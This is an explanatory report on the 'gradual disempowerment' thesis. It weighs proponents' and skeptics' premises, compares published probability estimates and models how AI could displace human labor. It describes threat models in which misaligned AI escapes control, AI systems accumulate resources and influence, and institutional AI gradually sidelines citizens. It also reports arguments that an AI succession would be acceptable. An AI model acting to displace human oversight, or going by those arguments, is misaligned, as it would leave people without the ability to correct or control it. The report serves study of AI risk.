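# Gradual Disempowerment: The Premises That Divide Proponents and Skeptics, and the Evidence That Would Decide Between Them

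## The argument and the premises in dispute

Gradual disempowerment is the claim that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence replaces them step by step, without any AI system seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Most earlier writing on catastrophic AI risk concerned a sudden event in which a very capable system escapes its makers' control and outmaneuvers everyone else. The paper considers what would happen if no such event came and AI just kept getting better and cheaper at the things people do. It concludes that humanity might still end up with no real say in its future.

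A shorter version, *Position* (2025), appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main meetings. By October 2026, CBS News had covered the idea in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026). Opinion remains split. In January 2026, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that studies large global problems, interviewed one of the paper's authors, the University of Toronto computer scientist David Duvenaud. Wiblin recalled that some readers thought the paper had identified an underrated problem, others found its scenarios very unlikely, and still others thought them likely but not necessarily bad. In this report, a proponent is anyone who thinks gradual disempowerment is a serious risk, and a skeptic is anyone who thinks it is unlikely, manageable, or not a distinct risk.

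### How the argument runs

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, states and cultures currently serve people tolerably well. One is explicit control, people's deliberate steering of institutions by voting, passing laws and choosing what to buy. The other is implicit alignment, the tendency of institutions to serve people because they need people's work, taxes, service or attention. A factory owner who doesn't care about the workers still has to pay them enough to turn up, and a dictator has to worry about whether soldiers will obey an order to fire on a crowd. Because no large institution has ever run without people, implicit alignment is easy to overlook, and nobody knows how much of people's present good treatment depends on it.

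Duvenaud thinks that how well states treat their citizens depends a great deal on whether they need them. He told 80,000 Hours that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because freedom, private property and self-determination were the best way to achieve growth. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. He sees a looser version of the same check in culture, where customs that ruined their followers tended to die out with them. His example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that rejected violence and sex and no longer exists.

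In the argument, AI is a cheaper alternative to people and replaces them not only in paid work but also in making management decisions, drafting laws, creating art, and providing companionship. Earlier machines took over some tasks and left people others to move to, but the argument assumes that AI will eventually do nearly all tasks better than people.

Proponents argue that competition would push people to keep replacing humans with machines. A hospital that insists on a human surgeon when a machine makes fewer mistakes looks reckless and loses patients. A company that waits for its managers to confer loses business to one that does not wait. Each replacement is sensible on its own terms, and the people making it may wish humans well. But organizations that hold out lose ground to those that don't, and eventually they no longer matter much.

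The paper's clearest example is a state that lives on taxes on AI profits. A government that draws its revenue from wages has selfish reasons to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content, because strikes, emigration and unrest all cost it money. If a handful of companies running AI systems supplied most of the revenue instead, citizens would become an expense, and the government would lose little money by offending them but could lose a great deal by offending the companies. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to rentier states, which live on oil or other resources and can ignore their people. Even if elections continue, the state loses its implicit alignment with its citizens and only explicit control is left to keep it responsive to them, just when AI gives the state new ways to shape what voters think and do.

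Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that if most people's only income is a government payment, the way to get ahead is to campaign for a bigger one, and politics fills with full-time activists. A government that wants stability, he argues, then has a reason to reduce people's say in politics.

Proponents hold that this could happen even in a world full of "aligned" AI systems, meaning, roughly, systems that do what their operators want. Short clickbait videos are an example. Viewers regret the hours they spend on them and producers know they are making junk, but a producer who switches to something better loses the audience. If every producer had an obedient AI, they would use it to make more effective clickbait.

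The last step is that the loss of influence becomes permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that permanent disempowerment requires both that people have lost meaningful influence and that they have no realistic means of restoring it. Proponents think the loss tends to be permanent because people would have lost the money, political weight and shared culture they would need to win influence back. This step has the least evidence behind it. Many populations have lost influence and later regained it, but mostly in societies that still needed their labor, so the historical record cannot settle the matter.

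### Where skeptics get off

Most skeptics accept part of this argument. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit complained that some readers accept his explanation of how people could lose their economic relevance, then balk at the consequences for the state and for culture. Skeptics do not all object to the same step, though, so a reply to one often fails to address another's objection.

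Some people doubt that AI will ever replace human work completely. Their main argument is the economic principle of comparative advantage. Even if machines are better at everything, machine time is limited, so it makes economic sense to use machines where their lead is greatest and leave the rest to people. Duvenaud accepts the principle, but he told 80,000 Hours that employing people has costs beyond the wage. Employers do not want 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour, because the supervision and mistakes would cost more than the work is worth, and adults could one day be in much the same position relative to machines. Wiblin thought economists had good reasons to expect mass unemployment to take a long time, but he did not think those reasons ruled it out permanently.

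Others trust ownership and law. In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen called the paper "one of the smarter arguments I have seen" but was "very far from convinced". He expected AI to be decentralized, with many human owners and lasting checks and balances, because developers were already copying the Chinese model DeepSeek for very little money. He also argued that, with or without AI, an individual has almost no bargaining power against a united society. But societies almost never unite to take what someone has, because the powerful do not collude enough. He thought Chinese and American AI systems would not collude much either.

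This is a good argument against a conspiracy, but the paper's mechanism is competition, and rivals can drive each other to replace people without ever communicating. Cowen's point about ownership is more damaging, because people who own the machines do not need wages.

A third position relies on political resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. People watch what is happening to them, interpret it, organize and fight back. They sometimes act on expectation alone, as when depositors who believe a rumor bring down a sound bank. On this view, a society that slid toward catastrophe without serious opposition would be unlike any that historians know. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, nonetheless credits the scenarios with bringing economic, political and cultural life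 into a debate that had been mostly about technology. The objection shows that resistance is probable but not that it would win, and the paper claims only that the future would branch, reverse or jump in ways the scenarios leave out.

The remaining skeptics think the danger is real but already known by other names. If AI systems obey whoever runs them, company owners and officeholders stay in charge, and the result is power concentration, in which a few people hold nearly all influence and the rest lose theirs. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* treats that as a pressing problem in its own right. If the systems do not obey, the problem is misaligned AI, which researchers were already studying. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has made the related argument that a system that truly serves a person or an organization will at some stage start working on the disempowerment problem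 on their behalf.

Duvenaud has conceded that this was an obvious objection and that the paper did not directly address it. Part of his answer is that AI may end up serving institutions, with no particular person in command. He imagines a government that deploys a slightly superhuman system internally. One faction wants its instructions to put world peace first, another wants domestic interests first, and the system gets a confused mix of both. Factions keep editing the instructions until they favor the growth of a particular power structure, which permanently marginalizes everyone outside it. He also doubts that grabbing power can be clearly distinguished from growing fast enough not to be overtaken, and asks whether founding a company counts as a power grab. But he partly conceded the objection in the 80,000 Hours interview, saying that the most likely course is for gradual losses to weaken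 people's hold on the state before something quicker, such as a coup, ends it. Two forecasters who expect exactly the same events could therefore report different probabilities, because one counts that course as power concentration and the other counts it as gradual disempowerment.

### What makes a disagreement matter

The argument has drawn many objections, so it helps to know which ones bear on the conclusion. A crux is a premise that two sides disagree about and that would change at least one side's conclusion if that side changed its mind about it. Here, that means that, with everything else held fixed, accepting the premise would noticeably raise the skeptic's estimate of the risk, or giving it up would noticeably lower the proponent's. A premise that would do neither is not a crux, even if the two sides argue about it at length.

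Settling whether machines will ever take over massage, a question that Kulveit says readers like to retreat to, would not settle the dispute. A proponent can grant that people will always want human masseurs without weakening the argument, because a state that needs its citizens only for massages has little reason to listen to them. Cowen's question of when humans were ever in control would not settle it either, because Duvenaud also thinks that people's control over their governments is weak. They disagree about why weak control has not ended badly. Cowen credits the absence of collusion, while Duvenaud credits states' need for their people.

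Duvenaud's self-described "empirical crux" is whether collective action problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. (A collective action problem is one in which everybody would gain from cooperating but each does better by holding out.) He pictures several small states in an arms race, each with a highly skilled AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate a halt, or they might invent cleverer threats and commitments that leave the states they represent worse off. He says he is not certain which.

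Such questions can be combined using conditional probability, the chance of one thing given that another is true. A commuter might have a 10 percent chance of being late on a clear morning and a 60 percent chance on a snowy one. If snow falls on 20 percent of mornings, the chance that it snows and the commuter is late is 20 percent of 60 percent, or 12 percent. Using the clear-morning figure would wrongly give 2 percent. A forecaster can easily make the same mistake with property rights, which look safe while governments answer to voters. The forecaster needs to estimate how safe those rights would be after governments had stopped answering to voters.

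A likelihood ratio measures how much an observation should change someone's belief. It is the probability of the observation if one side is right, divided by its probability if the other side is right. Suppose a colleague's coat is on its hook 90 percent of the time when she is in the building and 30 percent of the time when she has gone home. Seeing the coat has a likelihood ratio of three in favor of her being in, so someone who had thought the chances even should now put them at three to one. The corridor lights, which a timer switches on every evening, have a ratio of one and are no evidence either way. Much AI news also has a ratio close to one. For example, another company automating its customer service is about as likely if the proponents are right as if Cowen is.

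### The five premises

Most of the dispute is over five premises. In the table, "effective ownership" means being able to direct an asset and use its income, not just holding legal title to it. "Political responsiveness" means how much government policy changes when citizens' preferences change.

| Premise | What a proponent needs to be true | What a skeptic needs to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | AI does nearly all the work that gives people income and bargaining power, and does it more cheaply than they can. | Enough valuable work stays with people that employers and states go on depending on them. |
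| Property | Most people own too little to live on, or lose effective ownership of what they have. | Ownership is broad enough, and the law strong enough, that people keep both the income and the say that come with assets. |
| Political responsiveness | Governments stop heeding citizens whose taxes, work and military service they no longer need, even where elections continue. | Votes, courts and protest keep policy tied to what citizens want without that need. |
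| AI advice | People lack honest AI advisers, or get good warnings and cannot act on them. | Trustworthy advice reaches enough people early enough for them to change course. |
| Restraint among competitors | Companies and states that keep people in charge fall behind, and no agreement or rule prevents it. | Keeping people in charge costs little, or competitors manage to bind one another. |

In principle the skeptic has the easier task, because the proponent needs all five premises to go wrong, while a single one that holds could be enough to stop the process. But that premise would have to hold permanently and for most people, and the premises depend on one another. Courts protect property only while the state lets them, and whether problems in one area spread to others is itself disputed. AI advice has the broadest effect of the five, because people who see clearly what is happening can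 defend their property, their votes and their agreements. Duvenaud called it the biggest reason for hope in his interview with 80,000 Hours, but gave two reasons to doubt it: many people saw the First World War coming and could not stop it, and a government may not let its citizens have an AI that is good at organizing against the government.

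## Which outcome is being estimated

People use "gradual disempowerment" to mean at least four different futures, so a probability estimate means little unless the forecaster says which of them it covers.

In power concentration, most people lose their influence while a few owners, executives or officials keep theirs. In comfortable disempowerment, everyone loses influence but lives well. In harmful disempowerment, everyone loses influence and suffers poverty, oppression or death. In a beneficial handover, people hand decisions to AI that serves them, and they are better off as a result.

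Living standards do not tell these futures apart. Power concentration, for instance, need not leave anyone poor. The essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* includes a calculation about American billionaires giving 1 percent of their wealth to people abroad. Their wealth would have to double 16 times, or grow about 70,000-fold, before that 1 percent could provide the equivalent of $500,000 for every person on Earth. If the economy doubled every four months, that would take a little over five years. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can.)

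Comfort may also be temporary. Duvenaud told Wiblin that people might live for a long time in luxury but without influence while the machine economy grew around them. He expects the trouble to start when land, energy or another basic resource becomes scarce. He imagines ten or a hundred people living on an acre that could support millions of simulated minds, in a society that has come to see those people as selfish. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treats the loss of control as the baseline even if developers solve alignment, and he doubts that humans would survive it for long. If either is right, the same course of events could count as comfortable if judged in 2060 and harmful if judged in 2100.

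### Everyone, or nearly everyone

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how AI could enable coups, spent a couple of days on the gradual disempowerment paper and published notes he called very rough. He accepted that all humans could lose power even with alignment solved, but guessed that this was about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. His estimate is a ratio with no date attached, so it gives a probability only when combined with another estimate. For example, someone who put extreme power concentration at 20 percent would put all humans losing power this way at about 2 percent.

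Davidson's factor of ten applies only to whether everyone, rather than nearly everyone, loses power. He agrees that states may lose their reasons to look after citizens whose work they no longer need. But he cannot see how the American and Chinese leaders and the heads of the top AI companies would lose power as well, when they would own valuable assets and could ask truthful AI for advice. He finds the paper's mechanisms much more convincing as an account of how most people could lose influence while those who own capital and control AI keep theirs, without anyone setting out to seize power. If gradual disempowerment means that nearly everyone loses power, Davidson is hardly a skeptic. The factor of ten also leaves out intermediate alignment, in which AI does not seek power but does not fully serve its users either, a case he considers coherent and worth some consideration.

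Davidson faulted the paper's scenarios for being less plausible than a takeover by power-seeking AI or a coup. David Krueger, one of the paper's authors, replied that this set too high a bar, because the scenarios only had to be plausible enough to be worth considering. Davidson conceded the point and qualified his summary. Krueger is right that the scenarios deserve study, since a 2 percent chance of a permanent loss justifies a good deal of work, but his objection gives no reason to change the 2 percent estimate.

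Krueger and Kulveit do have arguments that bear on the ratio. Krueger thinks powerful people might knowingly accept a bargain that keeps them rich and powerful for a hundred years and then lets their AI do as it pleases with what they controlled. Everyone who accepts makes it harder for others to refuse, because those who refuse may lose power before their patience matters. Kulveit, like Duvenaud, expects a government's AI to serve the state as an institution, which would leave officials approving decisions they no longer shape. If the AI served the president personally, the republic would have become a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both citizens and the state to fight that.

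Kulveit's favorite comparison is the British monarch. Officials still collect taxes in the monarch's name, but the monarch can no longer spend them. A reader objected that English kings lost power through force or the fear of it. Charles I was executed, Parliament's supporters overthrew James II, and later kings yielded peacefully with those examples in mind. The monarchy shows that a ruler can keep the title and the palace after losing power, but it is poor evidence that rulers lose power without conflict.

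### What the published figures count

Wiblin asked Duvenaud to divide his probability of a bad outcome between sudden and gradual disempowerment. Duvenaud instead gave a single total of 70 to 80 percent for "doom" by 2100, meaning a world in which almost everything he values is gone. He said people might not literally be dead in that world, but might exist only as poor digital copies that nobody ever runs, in a civilization that no longer aims at anything worthwhile. His main reason was competition. Every animal so far has had to evolve into something alien to its ancestors or die out, and he thinks humans face the same choice by default.

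This figure covers sudden takeovers and the mixed course he thinks most likely, as well as gradual disempowerment. It is easy to misread as an estimate for gradual disempowerment alone, because the summary published with Wiblin's interview gives it right after describing the gradual thesis.

Wiblin then asked how far the estimate would fall if a future full of thriving intelligent beings counted as good, even if Duvenaud did not find what they do beautiful. Duvenaud said it would fall to 5 to 10 percent. The remaining risk is that a single power with mostly wrong values becomes permanently dominant. Competition, which causes most of the doom in the higher estimate, prevents it in the lower one. So about nine-tenths of the 70 to 80 percent depends on a judgment about what is valuable, which no evidence about AI could settle.

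In 2024, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, published separate estimates for sudden and gradual extinction. He put the chance that humanity loses control of one of the first AGI systems and dies out as a result at 35 percent. He added another 50 percent for a slower process he calls industrial dehumanization. In that process, industries that machines need, such as mining, construction, manufacturing and freight, become able to run without people, while industries that serve people, such as farming and health care, decline. Humanity then dies out from pollution, exhausted resources, war or a combination of these. He expected most of this risk to fall between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050.

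Critch later explained that the two figures do not overlap. If AI escapes control and then pushes people out of industry, he counts that case in the 35 percent. The 50 percent is therefore a share of all futures, including those in which the first danger has already killed everyone. Among the 65 percent of futures that get past the first danger, the chance of gradual extinction is 50 divided by 65, or about 77 percent. The 77 percent is comparable to estimates that assume developers have avoided an early disaster.

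Both of Critch's figures cover only extinction. They exclude a world in which people survive without influence, though Critch has written that, almost by definition, humans must keep some economic or political power over machines to avoid extinction. Someone who thinks a powerless humanity could survive for centuries might accept his whole account of industry and still reject his figures.

The largest recent survey in the area, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, also asks about deaths. In May and June 2026, it polled AI experts on the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance at 1 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100 if AI progress by 2030 is rapid, and at 0.08, 1 and 2 percent if it is slow.

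In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki give a formula that shows why such figures cannot stand in for the missing one. Let C be a civilization-scale catastrophe caused by AI, and let E be a permanent loss of humanity's future, whether through extinction, a collapse that cannot be undone or lasting disempowerment. Then

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C).

The last term covers gradual disempowerment that happens without a catastrophe. The survey's experts estimated a version of P(C), the chance of one kind of catastrophe, so their answers don't measure the last term. A forecaster who reports only the chance of catastrophe in effect treats that term as zero.

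A question about democracy in the same survey is closer to the subject. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25 percent chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040. This measures a loss of political influence, but voters can sometimes reverse such a loss, and the question would miss a country that keeps its elections while its government stops responding to them.

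The table shows which of the four futures each figure includes.

| Estimate | Power concentration | Comfortable disempowerment | Harmful disempowerment | Beneficial handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duvenaud, 70–80% by 2100 | Only if almost everything he values is gone | Probably not while people still live well | Yes, if severe | No |
| Critch, 50% for the gradual route | No | No | Only if everyone dies | No |
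| Davidson, about a tenth as likely as power concentration or a misalignment catastrophe | No | Yes | Yes, if alignment is solved | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 10% by 2100 if progress is rapid | Only if AI kills more than 10% of people | No | Only if AI kills more than 10% of people | No |

None of these numbers is a probability of gradual disempowerment as Kulveit and colleagues describe it. Averaging them would be meaningless.

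### Would better successors make it acceptable?

Some people expect humans to lose control and do not object. A commenter on *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* agreed that the loss was probably inevitable but argued that a peaceful one need not be bad. People loyal to the human species see a shrinking human share as a defeat, but on a more cosmopolitan view, AI systems with goals of their own could deserve to inherit the future as much as human children do.

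Duvenaud calls himself parochial on this point. If he, his family and most of humanity die, he counts that as doom or close to it, however interesting their replacements are. Loyalty aside, he thinks people's own minds determine what is valuable, so people should stay in charge and decide what happens, even if they eventually choose to fill the universe with other kinds of beings. Wiblin pointed out that if some things are valuable whether or not anyone believes it, machines might bring them about without human approval. Conscious machines might also have preferences that matter. Duvenaud allowed that people could die and the future still turn out as they would have wished, but he considered this a strange corner case, because if everyone has died, something else has probably gone horribly wrong.

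His argument is strongest against people who are unsure what is valuable, since keeping control leaves the choice open. It is weaker against someone who thinks AI minds already have a claim to resources, because human control then means one group decides how much another gets.

People's values also affect the forecast. From conversations with hundreds of colleagues, Critch estimates that more than 1 percent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 percent, would accept human extinction in the service of other goals. He expects people like them to drive industrial dehumanization, gaining power as it proceeds until machines replace them too. His sample is informal, and what people say in conversation is weak evidence of what they would build. Still, human replacement becomes more likely if many people with money and technical skill find it acceptable.

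### Getting richer while the human share vanishes

The dispute over values is sharpest when nobody breaks a law or takes anyone's property. In AXRP's *48* (2026), a podcast interview with Guive Assadi about property rights for AI, the host Daniel Filan describes a possible world around 2100 in which AI does basically all the work and people live off the land or companies they own.

People could grow richer while their share of total wealth shrinks, even if nobody steals from them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people own 99 percent of all wealth and AI systems own 1 percent, and that human wealth grows by 3 percent a year and AI wealth by 20 percent. After 50 years, people are more than four times as rich as they were but hold less than 5 percent of the total. After a century, they are 19 times as rich and hold about 0.002 percent. Whether human wealth would really grow so much more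 slowly is a separate question.

One participant in an online exchange that touched on Duvenaud's interview called this outcome a disaster and estimated a 15 to 30 percent chance of extinction. The participant thought about 90 percent of the remaining futures would be permanent disempowerment, or roughly 63 to 77 percent of all futures. They judged outcomes by whether individual people end up with resources on the scale of stars or only a few racks of servers, so humanity living in luxury on Earth would still have lost nearly everything it could have had.

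Another participant would not call it a tragedy if humans flourished on 10 percent of the galaxy and something alien used the rest. This participant cares much more about guarantees for people who already exist than about creating happy people in the future, and welfare for the living would cost very little in so large an economy. Both participants agree that a small share of resources can still provide a lot, but they disagree about whether it is a loss if the people who might have lived on the rest never exist.

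A third participant put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at around 40 percent, but counted only cases where AI systems gain resources mostly by illegitimate means. AI systems ending up with everything through trade would not count. The participant with the star-sized standard replied that such rules are too easy to game when one side is far more capable than the other.

Having only a tiny share of wealth is also a practical problem. Land and energy go to whoever can pay most for them, so a family 19 times richer than today could still lose its home to a machine economy that has grown millions of times over. Money also buys influence over laws and elections. People who call the outcome harmless have to assume that something other than wealth would protect those with such a small share.

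### Handing over decisions

Davidson complained that the gradual disempowerment paper seems throughout to treat handing decisions to AI as a loss. He wrote that humans are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that aligned AI could do better on all three counts. It could even increase people's effective control by getting them more of what they want. Refusing to hand over decisions could then be a grave mistake, and he compared leaving them to humans to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

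The Sienickis distinguish handing over work from losing influence by whether people can in practice shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangement. They do not think people need to supervise every action or understand every system. For example, a city that lets AI run its buses keeps its influence if it can switch to another system next year.

Davidson's best case, in which people irrevocably hand power to AI that governs them well forever, is still hard to classify under this test. They lose influence but gain nearly everything else. Whether that is bad depends on whether self-government is valuable in its own right or only as protection against bad rulers. People who value it only as protection should still care about being able to take power back, because at the time of the handover they may be unable to tell a faithful system from one that will slowly drift from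 its purpose. It is reasonable to count a beneficial handover as good as long as people can undo it, and to report an irrevocable one separately.

### A checklist for stating the outcome

Anyone who gives a probability should first answer four questions.

- Who loses? The answer should give a share of the population and say whether heads of government and owners of AI companies are among them.
- What do they lose? People can keep their income and lose their say in government, or keep both while their share of the world's wealth shrinks to almost nothing.
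- Can they get it back? The Sienickis note that failing to recover by some date does not prove a loss permanent. A forecaster needs a reason why recovery would stay out of reach.
- By what date? The point of no return may come long before the harm, as it does in Critch's forecast.

The forecaster should also say whether a coup that follows decades of decline counts. A complete statement might read: "By 2100, at least 99 percent of people have no practical way to influence their governments, their economies or their cultures, and no realistic way to regain one, because AI replaced them step by step and nobody suddenly seized power." Changing "at least 99 percent of people" to "everyone" can only lower the probability or leave it the same. The difference between the two probabilities is the chance that a few people keep their influence while the rest lose theirs. On Davidson's view, that case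 accounts for most of the probability.

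## How fast and how completely AI replaces human work

Proponents could be badly wrong about when AI will replace human work and still be right about the consequences. Kulveit and colleagues would reach the same conclusion if near-complete replacement took sixty years instead of ten.

Skeptics can argue that AI will never fully replace human work because some essential work will always need people. They can also argue that replacement will take so long that legislatures, courts and unions can find other ways to protect people's influence. Evidence about how fast replacement happens does little to settle whether it will be complete. Steamships eventually replaced sailing ships, though it took most of a century. Skeptics who rely on slow replacement also have to assume that institutions would use the time, although people often ignore a loss that takes decades.

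### What happens to the labor share

The labor share is the part of national income paid to people for their work. In the United States it has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century, according to the official and academic data series that Kulveit and colleagues cite. Proponents and skeptics would both have expected the share to stay stable with earlier machines, but they disagree about whether it will stay stable with AI.

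Economists study the question with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. A common version is

Y = A × [a × K^r + (1 − a) × L^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

Y is output, K is capital (here including AI systems and the chips they run on), L is labor, and A is general productivity. The weight a sets how much capital matters. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily businesses replace workers with capital. When the price of capital falls 1 percent relative to wages, businesses use 2 percent more capital per worker if σ is 2, but only 0.5 percent more if σ is 0.5.

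If employers pay workers what an extra hour of their work adds to output, the formula for the labor share is

labor share = (1 − a) / [(1 − a) + a × k^r],

where k is capital per worker, measured so that today's level is 1.

Suppose the capital weight is 0.4, so the labor share is 60 percent today, and capital per worker rises a hundredfold. If the elasticity is 2, then r is 0.5 and k^r is 10, so the labor share falls to 0.6/4.6, or about 13 percent. If the elasticity is 0.5, then r is −1 and k^r is 0.01, so the labor share rises to 0.6/0.604, or about 99 percent. If the elasticity is exactly 1, the labor share stays at 60 percent however much capital accumulates.

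The same formula gives output and pay. At an elasticity of 2, output per worker grows 21-fold and wages grow 4.6-fold, so workers are much richer even though their share of income has fallen sharply. At 0.5, output per worker grows only 1.66-fold and wages grow about 2.7-fold. Extra machines add little in that economy because there are too few people to work with them, and this scarcity also lets people earn nearly all the income. A skeptic who relies on a low elasticity should therefore not also expect AI to make the economy many times larger, unless something else raises productivity.

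Two forecasters who agree on how much capital there will be could put the labor share at 13 percent and 99 percent solely because they assume different elasticities of substitution between capital and labor. The historical record doesn't settle which assumption is right, because a steady labor share during a long rise in capital per worker is consistent with either an elasticity near 1 or a lower elasticity combined with technology that kept making workers more productive.

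The elasticity may also change as AI improves. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person has to decide what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems increasingly handle both the calculation and the reasoning about when to use it. Similarly, scanners make radiologists more valuable as long as radiologists are needed to use them, but a scanner that reads its own images and plans the treatment competes with radiologists. Elasticities estimated from older machines may therefore not apply to AI, because those machines needed operators. The capital weight can also rise as tasks pass from people to machines, which lowers the labor share even if the elasticity stays the same.

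### Restrepo's model of work after AGI

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo models the end point of this process. He assumes that for every kind of work, some finite amount of computing power can do what a person does, and that the total supply of computing power grows without limit. The model is therefore useful for working out what would follow if AI could do everything, but not for predicting whether it will be able to.

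Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is necessary for the economy to keep growing, and includes producing energy, moving goods, doing science and defending the country. Supplementary work could stay fixed in quantity while everything else grew, without becoming unaffordable. Possible examples are crafts, hospitality, the work of judges and academic economics. In the model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while some supplementary work may stay entirely human.

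In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

Y = p × (Q + H).

Q is the supply of computing power, H is the computing power needed to replicate everything people do, and p is the output from each unit. Because Q and H are added together, workers in Restrepo's economy raise output just as a few more data centers would, whereas in today's economy a shortage of workers limits what machines can produce. The labor share is H/(Q + H), which falls toward zero as Q grows. The earlier production function gives the same result when the elasticity is infinite.

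Restrepo's figures also give a rough idea of pace. Estimates of the human brain's computing power run from 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, so eight billion brains would come to between 8 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^27. A 2023 estimate puts the world's computers at about 10^21 combined. To match the brains, computing power would have to grow between 80,000-fold and 8 million-fold, which would take about 16 to 23 years if it doubled every year. These timescales are only illustrative, because an AI system may need far more or far less computing power than a brain to do the same job. But Restrepo cites a long-run physical ceiling of about 10^54, and if computing power came anywhere near that, human work would be a vanishingly small part of the total.

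AI could replace human work gradually or abruptly. If computing power is scarce, businesses automate a task only when they can spare the computing power, pay changes gradually, and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful and know-how is scarce, businesses automate a task as soon as somebody works out how, and employment in that task drops at once. When the last task a group of workers can do is automated, their pay must fall, because it had included a premium for being the only ones who could do it. This is a problem for skeptics who count on there being time to adapt, because a transition that takes decades for the whole economy could still hit each occupation within a year or two.

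Restrepo does not expect workers as a group to be worse off. If some of them withdrew to a zone without AI and produced what they used to produce, they would earn at least their old wages, so an efficient market must pay them at least as much outside the zone. This argument covers total wages, so some workers could still lose. It also requires that computing power and labor be the only scarce inputs. If land or energy is also scarce, the zone has to bid for it against the AI economy. Restrepo replies that people own the land and energy too, but their income then depends on whether they keep that property.

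The model gives much less reason for optimism about people's influence than about their jobs. Everyone could have work, and better-paid work than today, even if nothing important depended on it. If half of all workers stopped now, Restrepo writes, the economy would collapse, but "in the AGI world, we would not be missed." Full employment therefore would not refute the proponents. The skeptics' case requires bottleneck work that AI cannot do at any reasonable price.

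Work that seems to require a human presence is an obvious candidate for what might stay with people. Restrepo doubts this. He asks readers to imagine an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour. He also doubts that people would deny sick children the best medical care because it lacked a human touch. His argument is convincing for medicine, where patients mostly want to get well. It is weaker for serving on a jury or holding public office, where many people think it matters in itself that a person decides. But if a country reserves those jobs for people, it does so by law, and the protection ends if the law is repealed.

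### Why employers might refuse free labor

Restrepo also explains why comparative advantage does not reserve any essential job for people. If people did all the nursing and machines did everything else, machine output would keep doubling while the amount of nursing stayed fixed. Eventually nursing would be so scarce and valuable that it would become worthwhile to divert machines to it, even though they are relatively better at other things. Similarly, in the textbook example of trade, two countries each specialize in one good, but when one country is vastly larger than the other, it makes both. People could still find something worth trading, but they would no longer be the only supplier of anything the economy needs.

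Duvenaud goes further and doubts that employers would accept the trade at all. His example is that nobody would hire 12-year-olds, even at a dollar an hour. Economists call the obstacle transaction costs, which are the costs of arranging and supervising work, apart from the wage. Suppose an hour of a bookkeeper's work saves $10 of machine time. In Restrepo's model the bookkeeper earns $10. But if checking the work and correcting the mistakes costs $12, the employer would lose $2 even if the bookkeeper worked for free, so there would be no job even though comparative advantage still holds.

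Wiblin suggested in the 80,000 Hours interview that keeping people in the process would cause more delay over time. Once companies had redesigned their factories around machines and their offices ran at machine speed, everything else would have to wait for the person. He also expected machines eventually to do the work for less than it costs to feed a person. At that point, people might still be able to earn a wage, but it might be too low to live on.

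Skeptics can fairly reply that AI could also make people cheaper to employ, by training them, checking their work as they go and matching them to suitable tasks. In some jobs, such as gardening, mistakes also do little harm and slow work holds nobody up. Transaction costs would probably push people first out of fast, tightly connected work such as finance, logistics and weapons control, and last out of work that can be done slowly and independently. But people have the most bargaining power in the fast, connected work, which weakens the skeptics' reply.

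### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known argument for a slow transition in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and the much slower process in which people adopt the products and organizations change to suit them. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, when owners rearranged whole factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take a similar amount of time, especially where mistakes are dangerous and companies must learn how a system fails before they can rely on it.

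"AI as Normal Technology" uses the history of electricity to argue that AI will replace human work slowly. It also predicts that more and more human work will consist of directing and overseeing AI, but the history of electricity gives this claim much less support. AI systems can already check each other's work, which electric motors never could. People will keep the supervising jobs only if laws or customers demand it, or if supervision proves unusually hard to automate.

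Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect AI to spread faster than earlier machines. A business can copy an AI system for the cost of running it, whereas people need years of training to become experts. Employers must also pay social security contributions for their staff and meet minimum-wage and safety rules, and few of these obligations have an equivalent for AI. Companies and students may stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which would speed up replacement even before AI is ready to do the work.

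So far, companies have been quick to start using AI but slow to reorganize work around it. Genre and Parpais report on a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 companies from late February to early April 2026. Two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mostly in support functions. Productivity gains had been limited, but companies expected larger gains and moderate job losses over the next three years. The French Treasury, DG Trésor, nonetheless describes adoption as modest and says it is too early to know the total effect on employment.

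These companies have adopted AI but not yet reorganized their work around it, much as factories once installed electric motors before changing their layouts. Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted this, and so would a proponent who expects AI to replace human work by 2060. The survey is evidence only against the view that AI would replace most office workers within a few years of ChatGPT's release.

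### What has happened to jobs

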